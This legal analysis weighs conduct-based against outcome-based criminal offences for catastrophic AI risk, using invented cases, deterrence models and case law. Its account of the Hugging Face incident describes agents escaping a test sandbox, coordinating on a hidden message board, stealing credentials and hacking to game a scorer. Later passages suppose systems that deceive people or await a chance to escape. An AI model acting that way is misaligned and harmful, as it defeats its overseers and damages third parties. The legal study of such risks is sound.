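# Conduct-based versus outcome-based criminal offences for catastrophic AI risk

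## How criminal offences are built, and four cases to test them on

A conduct-based offence is complete as soon as a person does something prohibited, or fails to do something required, whether or not anyone is harmed. An outcome-based offence is committed only if a specified harm results. Under English road traffic law, a motorist who drives dangerously commits one offence, and a motorist who kills someone by driving dangerously commits a different, more serious one, even if the two drove in exactly the same way.

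The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence because since 2025 legislators have begun to enact and propose criminal offences aimed at the people and companies behind dangerous AI systems. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A legislature that wants to criminalise reckless behaviour by such a company has to decide whether prosecutors can bring charges once the company creates a dangerous risk, once it breaks a safety rule, or only once people are killed or injured.

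### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide a crime into elements, and the prosecution must normally prove each one beyond reasonable doubt. The offence of causing death by dangerous driving illustrates most types of element. The act is driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The circumstance is that the driving takes place on a road or in another public place. The result is another person's death, and causation is the link between the driving and the death. Dangerous driving is also an offence on its own, with the same act and circumstance, but the prosecution does not have to prove a death or a causal link.

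An omission can count as the act only if the defendant had a legal duty to do something. A parent who lets a child starve commits a crime, but in England and most American states, a stranger who walks past a drowning child does not. Likewise, a developer's failure to run a safety test can be a crime only if some law required the company to run it.

To prove causation, prosecutors usually have to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the two are connected closely enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Another person's free and deliberate act can break that connection, so it could be hard to prove that a developer caused the harm if a terrorist used its model to build the weapon.

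The remaining element is fault, or *mens rea*, which is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that the prosecution must prove. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for many state criminal codes, ranks fault in levels. English law uses similar ideas but defines them less neatly. The table adds strict liability as the lowest level and applies each level to a builder who drops a beam from a roof and kills a passer-by.

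| Fault | Meaning | The builder |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person aims at the result | Wants to hit the passer-by |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result, or aware of the relevant fact | Wants only to clear the roof, but sees that the beam will hit him |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Realises that someone may be below and drops it anyway |
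| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never thinks about the street |
| Strict liability | The prosecution need not prove fault on at least one element | Checked the street with care, and is guilty all the same |

Ordinary negligence is usually enough to support a claim for damages, but legislators and courts tend to require more for serious crimes. They may require gross negligence, which is a failure so far below reasonable care that it deserves criminal punishment, even if the person never noticed the risk. Wilful breach means deliberately breaking a legal duty, usually knowing that the conduct is unlawful. A person may commit it while sincerely believing that nobody is at risk.

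The required fault can also vary between the elements of a single crime. A driver can be guilty of causing death by dangerous driving without foreseeing a death. Strict liability for a whole serious crime is much rarer. As Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict liability to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. The Court presumes a fault requirement where the punishment and stigma are severe.

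A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute a person's mental state to it. American courts hold a corporation responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their employment and for its benefit. The English approach is narrower and requires a senior manager acting within his or her authority. According to Slabe, both systems depend on a human being with a guilty mind, and an AI system is neither an employee nor a manager.

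### Crimes that do not need a victim

Some crimes without a victim work differently from dangerous driving. Inchoate offences, chiefly attempt and conspiracy, cover steps towards another crime. A burglar caught forcing a window has attempted burglary, even though they have stolen nothing. Two people who agree to rob a shop have committed conspiracy, even if they never reach it.

Endangerment offences punish people for creating risk, even if they did not plan to do harm. Some require proof that the conduct put people in actual danger (concrete endangerment), as when a man throws bricks from a bridge onto a busy motorway. Others ban a type of conduct because it is usually dangerous (abstract endangerment), as when someone over the alcohol limit drives home along an empty road. Procedural breaches are further removed from injury. An excellent driver who never obtained a licence commits an offence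 by driving, and her skill is no defence.

### Catastrophic risk, required tests and thresholds

A catastrophic AI risk is, loosely, the possibility that an AI system will contribute to deaths or destruction on a very large scale. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The scenarios it lists include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

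Developers test models for such dangers, for instance by asking them to break into practice computers or work through the steps of a dangerous experiment. A required test is one that a statute, regulation or licence obliges the developer to run. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the Department of Energy set up a testing programme for advanced AI, covering loss of control among other things, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

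A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model is considered dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards or to be kept out of use. Most well-known thresholds are in developers' own safety policies, and crossing one is not a crime unless a legislature makes it one.

### The four cases

The following cases are invented. In each, the law requires certain tests before deployment, which here means the developer putting the model to use inside the company or releasing it to the public.

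**Case 1.** A developer is in a hurry, so it skips a required test of whether its model helps users with biological weapons. The model is in fact safe. Researchers run the test afterwards and find that the model gives no such help.

**Case 2.** A developer runs every required test, the longest of which lasts an hour, and its model passes. But the developer's engineers have seen that the model starts looking for ways into outside networks when it is left running for several days. Senior managers read the engineers' memo about this and deploy the model.

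**Case 3.** A developer's own results show that its model has passed a danger threshold. The model can disable hospital computer systems without human help, and the safeguards that should accompany that ability do not exist yet. Senior managers know this and deploy the model anyway, but no harm results.

**Case 4.** The company, the model, the test results and the managers' knowledge are the same as in case 3. This time the model shuts down hospital systems, and 200 people die. Nobody disputes that the model caused the deaths.

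| | Required test skipped? | Model dangerous? | Managers knew? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Yes | No | No danger to know of | 0 |
| Case 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Case 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Case 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 200 |

An offence of skipping required tests covers the developer whose model was harmless but not the one that used its test results as an excuse. An offence that requires deaths covers only case 4, although the managers in case 3 made the same decision with the same information. The outcome in case 3 also depends on who set the threshold. If it is in a statute, deployment breaks a statutory rule, but if it is only in company policy, a prosecutor would need an offence based on the danger itself.

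### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task by itself, issuing commands and using software. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, then moved through OpenAI's research computers to one connected to the internet. They then got into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July.

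The company let three outside investigators examine what had happened, two from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been working on tasks that were impossible by mistake, and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI's first explanation was that the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They also describe agents that recognised the attack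 was outside their assigned tasks and still took part.

These findings have limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. More importantly for criminal law, the investigation examined the agents' behaviour, whereas a prosecutor would need to establish what people at OpenAI had foreseen.

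The episode does not fit any of the four cases well. Unlike case 3, it did real damage, but nobody died. It happened during a test of dangerous capabilities, so a law that only required such tests would not have prevented it. It does make case 2 look less contrived, because hundreds of agents tried to obtain a pass they had not earned. It also revived the question of thresholds. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability.

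### The legal response

Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. He also cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena's conclusion that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

Public officials moved quickly, mostly by asking for information. On 3 August, a coalition of fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, a member of the coalition, followed with a subpoena three weeks later. By September, Hawley was leading a Senate inquiry (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026), and by the start of November, Delaware had served its own investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI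 following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The advocacy group LASST also sued in September, asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The suit is civil, so it cannot lead to a criminal conviction. Bonta argues that the company's practices endanger infrastructure and the public and so amount to a public nuisance under state law, and that its promises about safety deceived people. He wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He described the attack as one of "80 known incidents" in a statement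 quoted by The Straits Times (2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

California's accusations against OpenAI involve different levels of fault. The complaint alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", which means it knew of a circumstance, the missing safeguards. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). That is the language of negligence, because it describes what OpenAI should have expected, whether or not anyone there did expect it. The difference between knowledge and negligence could decide a criminal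 case. For example, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the main federal hacking statute covers only knowing or intentional unauthorised access, and that no human at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone.

Each new incident makes it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such a breakout could say it did not know its models might behave that way. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed intrusions by their own models before the end of August. Kajunju would treat a repetition as "knowing". Recklessness seems a better fit under the Model Penal Code's definitions, since a developer that has read about earlier breakouts knows that another is possible but is not practically certain of it. Hawley has also chosen recklessness. In late September he announced plans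 for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both, Roll Call reported.

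## The argument that punishment after a catastrophe comes too late

An outcome-based offence makes a developer careful only through fear of what a court may do after people have been hurt. For most dangers this works tolerably well. A fatal crash or a factory fire leaves behind a court, a defendant, and plenty of other drivers and factory owners to deter. Supporters of conduct-based offences doubt that an AI catastrophe would do the same. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

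1. A threat of punishment deters people only if they believe that someone may carry it out.
2. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody may be able to carry it out. There may be no working court, no surviving defendant, or no future developers for the punishment to deter.
3. Even if the courts would survive, a developer who expects a model to behave well gives little weight to a penalty that depends on its behaving badly.
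4. The law must therefore attach the threat to the risky conduct, which prosecutors can punish while there are still people to protect.

### Comparing the two threats

Economists measure a threat by its expected sanction, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by its probability. The economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, assumes in his basic model that people commit an act if the benefit to them exceeds the expected sanction. For an outcome-based offence, the catastrophe has to happen and then the prosecution has to succeed:

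Expected sanction = P(catastrophe) × P(conviction after a catastrophe) × sentence

For a conduct-based offence, the catastrophe drops out:

Expected sanction = P(detection and conviction) × sentence

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to deploy the model in case 3. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the chance of her conviction afterwards at 20%, and the sentence would be 20 years. The expected sanction is 0.01 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.04 years, or about 15 days. Now suppose deploying the model is itself a crime with a two-year sentence, and the chance of detection and conviction is 30%. The expected sanction is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years, or about seven months, which is 15 times as long even though the sentence is a tenth as long. A legislature would have to raise the sentence for causing a catastrophe to 300 years to produce the same expected sanction.

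These numbers are only illustrations, and others reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Outcome-based (years) | Conduct-based (years) | Stronger threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.6 | Conduct-based |
| Manager puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.6 | Conduct-based |
| No court survives the catastrophe | 0 | 0.6 | Conduct-based |
| Manager puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | Outcome-based |
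| Risk of catastrophe is 5%, conviction afterwards 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | Outcome-based |
| Detection and conviction for the conduct is 1% | 0.04 | 0.02 | Outcome-based |

With everything else unchanged, the ranking reverses if the manager puts the risk of catastrophe above 15%, or if the chance of detection and conviction for the conduct falls below 2%. The 2% threshold should worry supporters of conduct-based offences more, because a skipped test or an ignored memo can stay inside a company for years, while two hundred deaths are hard to hide. If nobody investigates the conduct, a conduct-based offence may deter less than an outcome-based one.

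Optimism about the risk weakens the threat of punishment for causing a catastrophe, but not the threat of punishment for the conduct itself. A manager who thinks the risk is 0.1% expects, on average, a day and a half in prison for causing a catastrophe, but still seven months for the conduct. However, if the conduct-based offence requires recklessness, prosecutors must show that she knew of a substantial risk, and a sincere optimist may not have known. She would not have this excuse if the offence were skipping a required test.

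The arithmetic leaves out other things too. Some people fear a small chance of a very long sentence more than its expected length would suggest. Seven months may also be too little to deter someone who expects to become extremely rich. A legislature can also create both offences, so that the manager faces both threats.

### Shavell on when the law should act

Shavell had worked on the general problem since the 1980s, with hazards such as fires and pollution in mind. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), he compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules set beforehand. He thought the choice should depend on four things: whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, whether that party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

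A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the comparison into mathematics. A company spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If an accident would do harm *h*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises total cost:

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

A company that has only lawsuits to fear minimises its own cost instead:

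*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the probability that someone sues after an accident, and *y* is the company's assets. The company pays the smaller of *h* and *y*, because it cannot pay more than it has. If victims always sue and the company can always pay in full, the two expressions are identical and the company takes the right amount of care. If *q* is zero, the company has no financial reason to take any care, however large the harm. A catastrophe that destroyed the courts would make *q* zero. In an extended version of the model, companies that underestimate the harm take even less care.

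Safety rules have a different weakness in the model. The regulator does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell concluded that rules and lawsuits usually work best together, but that lawsuits add nothing to rules if *q* or *y* is low enough.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives an example closer to the choice between offences. An act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If the law penalises him only when the harm occurs, it cannot deter him unless he has at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. If he is instead certain to face a penalty of 100 for the act itself, the law can deter him as long as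 he has at least 50 to lose.

Shavell (1985) observed in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that the fine needed to deter someone may exceed everything the person owns, in which case the threat of prison helps. But prison terms are limited too, since nobody can serve 300 years. Punishing a dangerous act even if it causes no harm addresses this limit by making punishment more likely instead of more severe. Shavell uses this to explain why the law punishes a gunman who misses. Someone thinking of shooting then has to fear prison whether or not the bullet hits.

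According to one part of the theory, the less the state knows about a risk compared with the person taking it, the stronger the case for waiting for harm, because harm is evidence that the act was dangerous. Developers usually know much more about their models than officials do. In fire safety, according to Shavell, the state handles this problem by regulating only what it can judge with some confidence. It requires hotels to install sprinklers but does not decide how much wood they may keep in the basement. A required test is like a sprinkler, because an inspector can check whether the company ran it. Case 2, in which managers had to decide what to make of a memo about the model's behaviour over several days, is more like the wood, because officials would find it harder to judge.

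The theory also does not show that early intervention has to be criminal. The state can refuse a licence, fine the company or ask a judge to order changes, as California is doing in its suit against OpenAI. Shavell would use fines before prison because they cost society less, and a fine for skipping a test only has to exceed what the company gains by skipping it. Supporters of prison sentences must therefore also argue, for example, that managers care little about fines that shareholders pay.

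Any early intervention depends on finding out what companies are doing. Shavell suggests paying whistleblowers, since people inside an organisation often know about its violations.

### Would there still be a court?

Daniel Filan raised the same difficulty in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, saying that if a company destroys the world, "It's too late to sue." Weil, a law professor, replied that extinction is one of several harms for which victims could not in practice collect compensation. Some disasters would leave survivors but stop the legal system from working. Others would cause more damage than the company could pay for. A company whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt, leaving most of the damages unpaid. He believed that insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion.

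Bankruptcy is a bigger problem for civil law than for criminal law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms that would cost more than it is worth. But a court can still imprison the managers of a bankrupt company. An outcome-based offence can therefore deter them from causing some disasters too expensive for damages to deter.

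Only the very worst disasters would leave nobody able to punish the developer, and many of the disasters that legislators worry about are smaller than that. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. After case 4, with 200 dead, the courts would still be functioning and prosecutors would be under heavy pressure to bring charges. A 20% chance of conviction might then be too low an estimate, although fault could still be difficult to prove.

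How much those disasters should count depends on how likely they are. Weil gave Filan the example of a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. That is 100 expected deaths from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion would count only 8 expected deaths from it, and would have much less reason to give up on outcome-based law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil holds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would be impossible.

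Developers would also die in an extinction, so they have a reason to be careful apart from legal punishment. A manager with 40 years left who takes a 1% risk of dying loses 0.4 years of life on average, which is ten times the expected sanction for causing a catastrophe in the original example. Weil accepts this, but thinks the developers' incentive falls well short of the value of eight billion lives and all future generations.

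### Near misses

Outcome-based liability can begin before a catastrophe if a smaller accident happens first. Weil's proposal for civil law relies on this. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred become ill. They sue and receive ordinary damages for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the much worse harm that might have happened, based on what the developer should have known about the risk when it deployed the system.

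The extra damages would come to about $81 billion, based on the probabilities that Weil gave Filan and a value of $10 million per life, which Filan says US regulators use. Weil would spread this total across the cases in which victims can collect, and would assign more of it to accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

The proposal mixes the two kinds of liability. Nobody can sue until someone has been hurt, but the size of the penalty depends on the risk. A criminal version might be an offence of causing injury, with a sentence that rises with the danger the defendant created. It would still not cover case 3, where the managers were lucky and nobody was hurt.

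According to the AXRP interview, US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Weil doubts that judges will relax the recklessness requirement on their own, though state legislatures could. He adds that the damages could work even if no near miss occurs, because companies that expect to pay for near misses may take enough care to prevent them.

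Some dangerous systems may give no warning, which is a harder problem. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his method would not work for uninsurable risks of this kind. An article in Noema on the same proposal describes how a system that understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil also worries that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely.

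The Hugging Face break-in shows that at least some AI systems fail in visible ways before they kill anyone. It also shows a weakness in relying on victims to sue, since Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead. A prosecutor would have depended less on Hugging Face's cooperation.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors would use civil liability mainly to support regulation, and to fill the gap until regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His main reason, as he explained to Filan, is that liability works even if the government does not know how to make a model safe, because the companies have to work that out themselves.

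### Anthropic and California's SB 1047

Anthropic used much the same reasoning in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety. The dispute was almost entirely about civil penalties, but it involved the same choice between acting before harm and after it. The bill required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety and security protocol that met certain standards. If a protocol fell short, the state could sue for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt.

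In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked for a "deterrence model" instead. Companies would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices and that the state might get them wrong. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the first product launch under it had still exposed many ambiguities.

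The letter also claimed that this approach would appeal to sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". But members of the public would share the peril without having had a say in the decision. The too-late argument is strongest when the developer is a sceptic, because sceptics are the least likely to worry about liability for a catastrophe.

Anthropic would still have allowed the state to act before harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. The last category might well have covered the managers in case 3. Anthropic also asked legislators to remove the bill's references to criminal penalties and perjury, which it considered inessential.

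Legislators adopted many of these changes in August. Under the amended bill, the state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The amendments also removed the perjury provision, but the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt.

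On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still thought the power to seek injunctions could allow overreach. It also expected the case for detailed rules to grow as the industry matured, perhaps in as little as two or three years (August 2026 at the earliest).

Both chambers passed the bill on 28 and 29 August (Crouse 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*), and Newsom vetoed it in September. The part of his veto message that appears in IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* concerns the bill's scope, not the timing of penalties. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

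California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed the following year, is closer to the limited enforcement Anthropic had been willing to keep. The state can seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework or to follow the one it has, even if no one has been hurt.

Some proposals still apply only after harm has occurred. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without victims having to prove negligence or a defect. It would apply only after at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm to the few hundred patients in Weil's clinical trial could fall below that threshold, leaving them to rely on existing law.

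## Offences that wait for harm: manslaughter and failure to prevent

After a disaster like case 4, in which a model shuts down hospital systems and 200 people die, English prosecutors could charge the managers with gross negligence manslaughter and the company with corporate manslaughter under existing law. American prosecutors would probably use state laws on reckless or negligent homicide.

### What the prosecution must prove

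According to the CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, a conviction requires proof of five things:

1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
2. The defendant negligently breached that duty.
3. It was reasonably foreseeable at the time that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death.
4. The breach caused the death.
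5. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it deserves criminal punishment.

The duty is easy to establish between a doctor and a patient, but harder between an AI developer and a patient in a hospital that never bought the developer's model. In new situations, courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides were closely enough connected, and whether imposing a duty would be fair, and it is uncertain how they would answer for a developer. A duty can also arise when a person helps to create a situation that he knows, or ought to know, has become life-threatening. He must then normally take reasonable steps to save others. This could cover managers who learn that their model is running out of control in a hospital network and do nothing.

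The jury decides whether there was a breach by comparing the defendant with a competent person in the same role. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and the CPS applies this idea to builders and electricians too. Very few companies train frontier models, and if they all skipped the same precaution, each could cite the others' practice in its defence.

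The third element is hard to apply to unlikely catastrophes. The risk must be one of death, and judges in an earlier case said a serious risk is more than a possibility nobody can rule out. The one-in-10,000 risk in Weil's example may be too remote, even though it is a risk of a million deaths, because the test concerns how serious and obvious the risk of death was.

### The skipped eye examination

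The Court of Appeal case *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017) arose from a routine eye test that Rose, an optometrist, gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker in February 2012. She had a statutory duty to examine the backs of his eyes. Photographs from that day showed a swollen optic nerve, which a competent optometrist would have referred urgently, but she recorded no concerns. Five months later he died from a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons could have treated. A jury convicted Rose of manslaughter.

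On appeal, the court decided that the jury could not consider what Rose would have known if she had done the examination properly. The boy appeared healthy at the time of the breach, and a reasonable optometrist would have foreseen only that skipping the examination might mean missing something life-threatening. The Law Gazette reports that this was not enough for manslaughter, though symptoms pointing to danger might have changed the result. The judges feared that professionals would otherwise become guilty of manslaughter for leaving out routine eye or blood tests. They quashed the conviction and left the breach to Rose's regulator.

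2 Hare Court (2017), a set of barristers' chambers in London, sees no legal distinction between medical cases and health and safety cases here. On that view, if the model in case 1 had been dangerous and someone had used it to kill 200 people, a jury deciding what the managers should have foreseen could not consider what the skipped test would have revealed. A rule that protects professionals from hindsight would therefore leave managers who chose not to test in a better position than the managers in case 4, who ran the tests and read the results.

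The gap is smaller if there were other warnings. The CPS stresses that an omission can still be enough against a background of "cogent and unambiguous warnings". Prosecutors could point to an earlier model's test results or other companies' disclosures. But the warning has to indicate a risk of death. The memo in case 2 describes a model looking for ways into outside networks, which is alarming but does not obviously mean anyone will die.

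Senior managers may also escape conviction because nobody told them about the danger. *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019) concerned a 15-year-old girl who died after eating a takeaway meal containing peanut. Her friend had written "nuts, prawns" on the online order. The restaurant's manager saw the note, but there was no evidence that Kuddus, the sole director, who was cooking that night, had seen it. He had failed in his duty to set up a system for handling allergies. The Court of Appeal still quashed his manslaughter conviction, because the trial judge had wrongly let the jury treat the business's knowledge as Kuddus's own. It added that a failure to set up safety systems could justify a conviction in another case.

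Kuddus had already pleaded guilty to two safety offences that did not require a death, and those convictions stood. The same lapse was therefore criminal under conduct-based law but was not manslaughter.

### Causation through users and machines

A breach must make more than a trivial contribution to the death, but it does not have to be the only cause. If the breach is an omission, the jury must be sure that the victim would otherwise have lived, which is hard to prove. In *R v Broughton* (2020), the defendant had failed to get help for his girlfriend after she took a drug he had given her at a music festival. An expert thought that prompt treatment would have given her a 90% chance of survival. The judges quashed his conviction because the 10% chance that she would have died anyway left room for reasonable doubt (2 Hare Court, 2020).

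If a developer skipped a test, the prosecution would have to prove that the test would have found the danger and that the developer would then have acted on the result. Under the reasoning in *Broughton*, a test that catches nine dangerous models in ten might not be reliable enough to prove the first point. Case 4 avoids this difficulty because the managers actively deployed the model.

Prosecutors face a different problem when a person uses a model to cause harm, because the developer can argue that the user's own choice caused the death. Bernard Rebelo made this argument after he sold DNP, a toxic chemical, as a slimming aid and a young woman died from taking it. The jury had to consider whether her choice to take it was, or might have been, fully free, voluntary and informed. If so, Rebelo had only "set the scene" for her death. The jury convicted him, and the Court of Appeal (2021) found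 nothing wrong with the judge's directions. A terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help is likely to be acting much more freely than Rebelo's customer, so the developer would have a stronger argument than Rebelo did.

Prosecutors might find causation easier to prove when an attack is autonomous. If a model shuts down a hospital without instructions from anyone, no free human choice comes between the deployment and the deaths. The defence would have to persuade a court to treat software as an independent actor.

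### Companies, and American law

A charge against the company avoids some of these obstacles. The CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains that, under a 2007 Act, the jury considers how the whole organisation managed its activities and can add together the failings of several people. Senior management must have played a substantial part. The prosecution must still show a duty of care and a gross breach that caused a death. It does not have to show a serious and obvious risk of death, since a company cannot foresee anything. The gap left by *Rose* is therefore much narrower for companies than for individuals.

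Jurors in a corporate manslaughter trial may consider near misses, cost-cutting and a company's failure to follow its own written procedures, which could include a frontier developer's safety policy. The offence covers foreign companies if the fatal harm occurs in the UK, so an American developer could face trial over deaths in a London hospital. But the only punishment for the offence itself is a fine, normally between £180,000 and £20 million. Individuals cannot be guilty of it, even as accessories, so to imprison a manager the prosecution must prove the individual offence of manslaughter.

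American prosecutors have struggled to convict manufacturers of reckless killing. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors alleged that executives knew about the design flaw and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" by the company. They instead charged the backup driver, who was distracted by a streaming device.

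Specific warnings can change the outcome of a case. In *People v. Knoller*, two large dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. Their owner knew she was not strong enough to hold them, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later held that this charge requires awareness of endangering someone's life, but not awareness that death is highly probable. A developer whose agents keep breaking into other companies' systems has also been warned, although most of those warnings are about harm to computers rather than danger to human life.

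Charging the developer as an accomplice to a user's crime would be harder still, because American law generally requires proof that an accomplice wanted the crime to succeed. Prosecutors accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security suggests it mattered that FedEx treated those pharmacies like its other customers. A developer selling access to a general-purpose model could also argue that it treated the offending user like any other customer.

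### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new corporate offence that would remove several of these obstacles. The prosecution would have to prove two elements:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The defendant developed the system and deployed it, either internally or publicly.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe adapts this structure from a British offence of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. He also cites an American precedent, TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea, which involved a federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an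 adequate programme against money laundering.

Putting the burden of proof on the company would largely close the gap left by *Rose*. A developer that had skipped a test could not simply plead ignorance, because it would have to show that its precautions were reasonable even without the test. Prosecutors would also not need to identify a manager with a guilty mind.

Slabe does not set the threshold, though much depends on it. He wants a criminal court to judge the precautions at issue in the Hugging Face break-in, but a threshold high enough to cover only catastrophes would exclude that break-in. The second element also leaves a gap if thieves steal a dangerous model before its developer deploys it.

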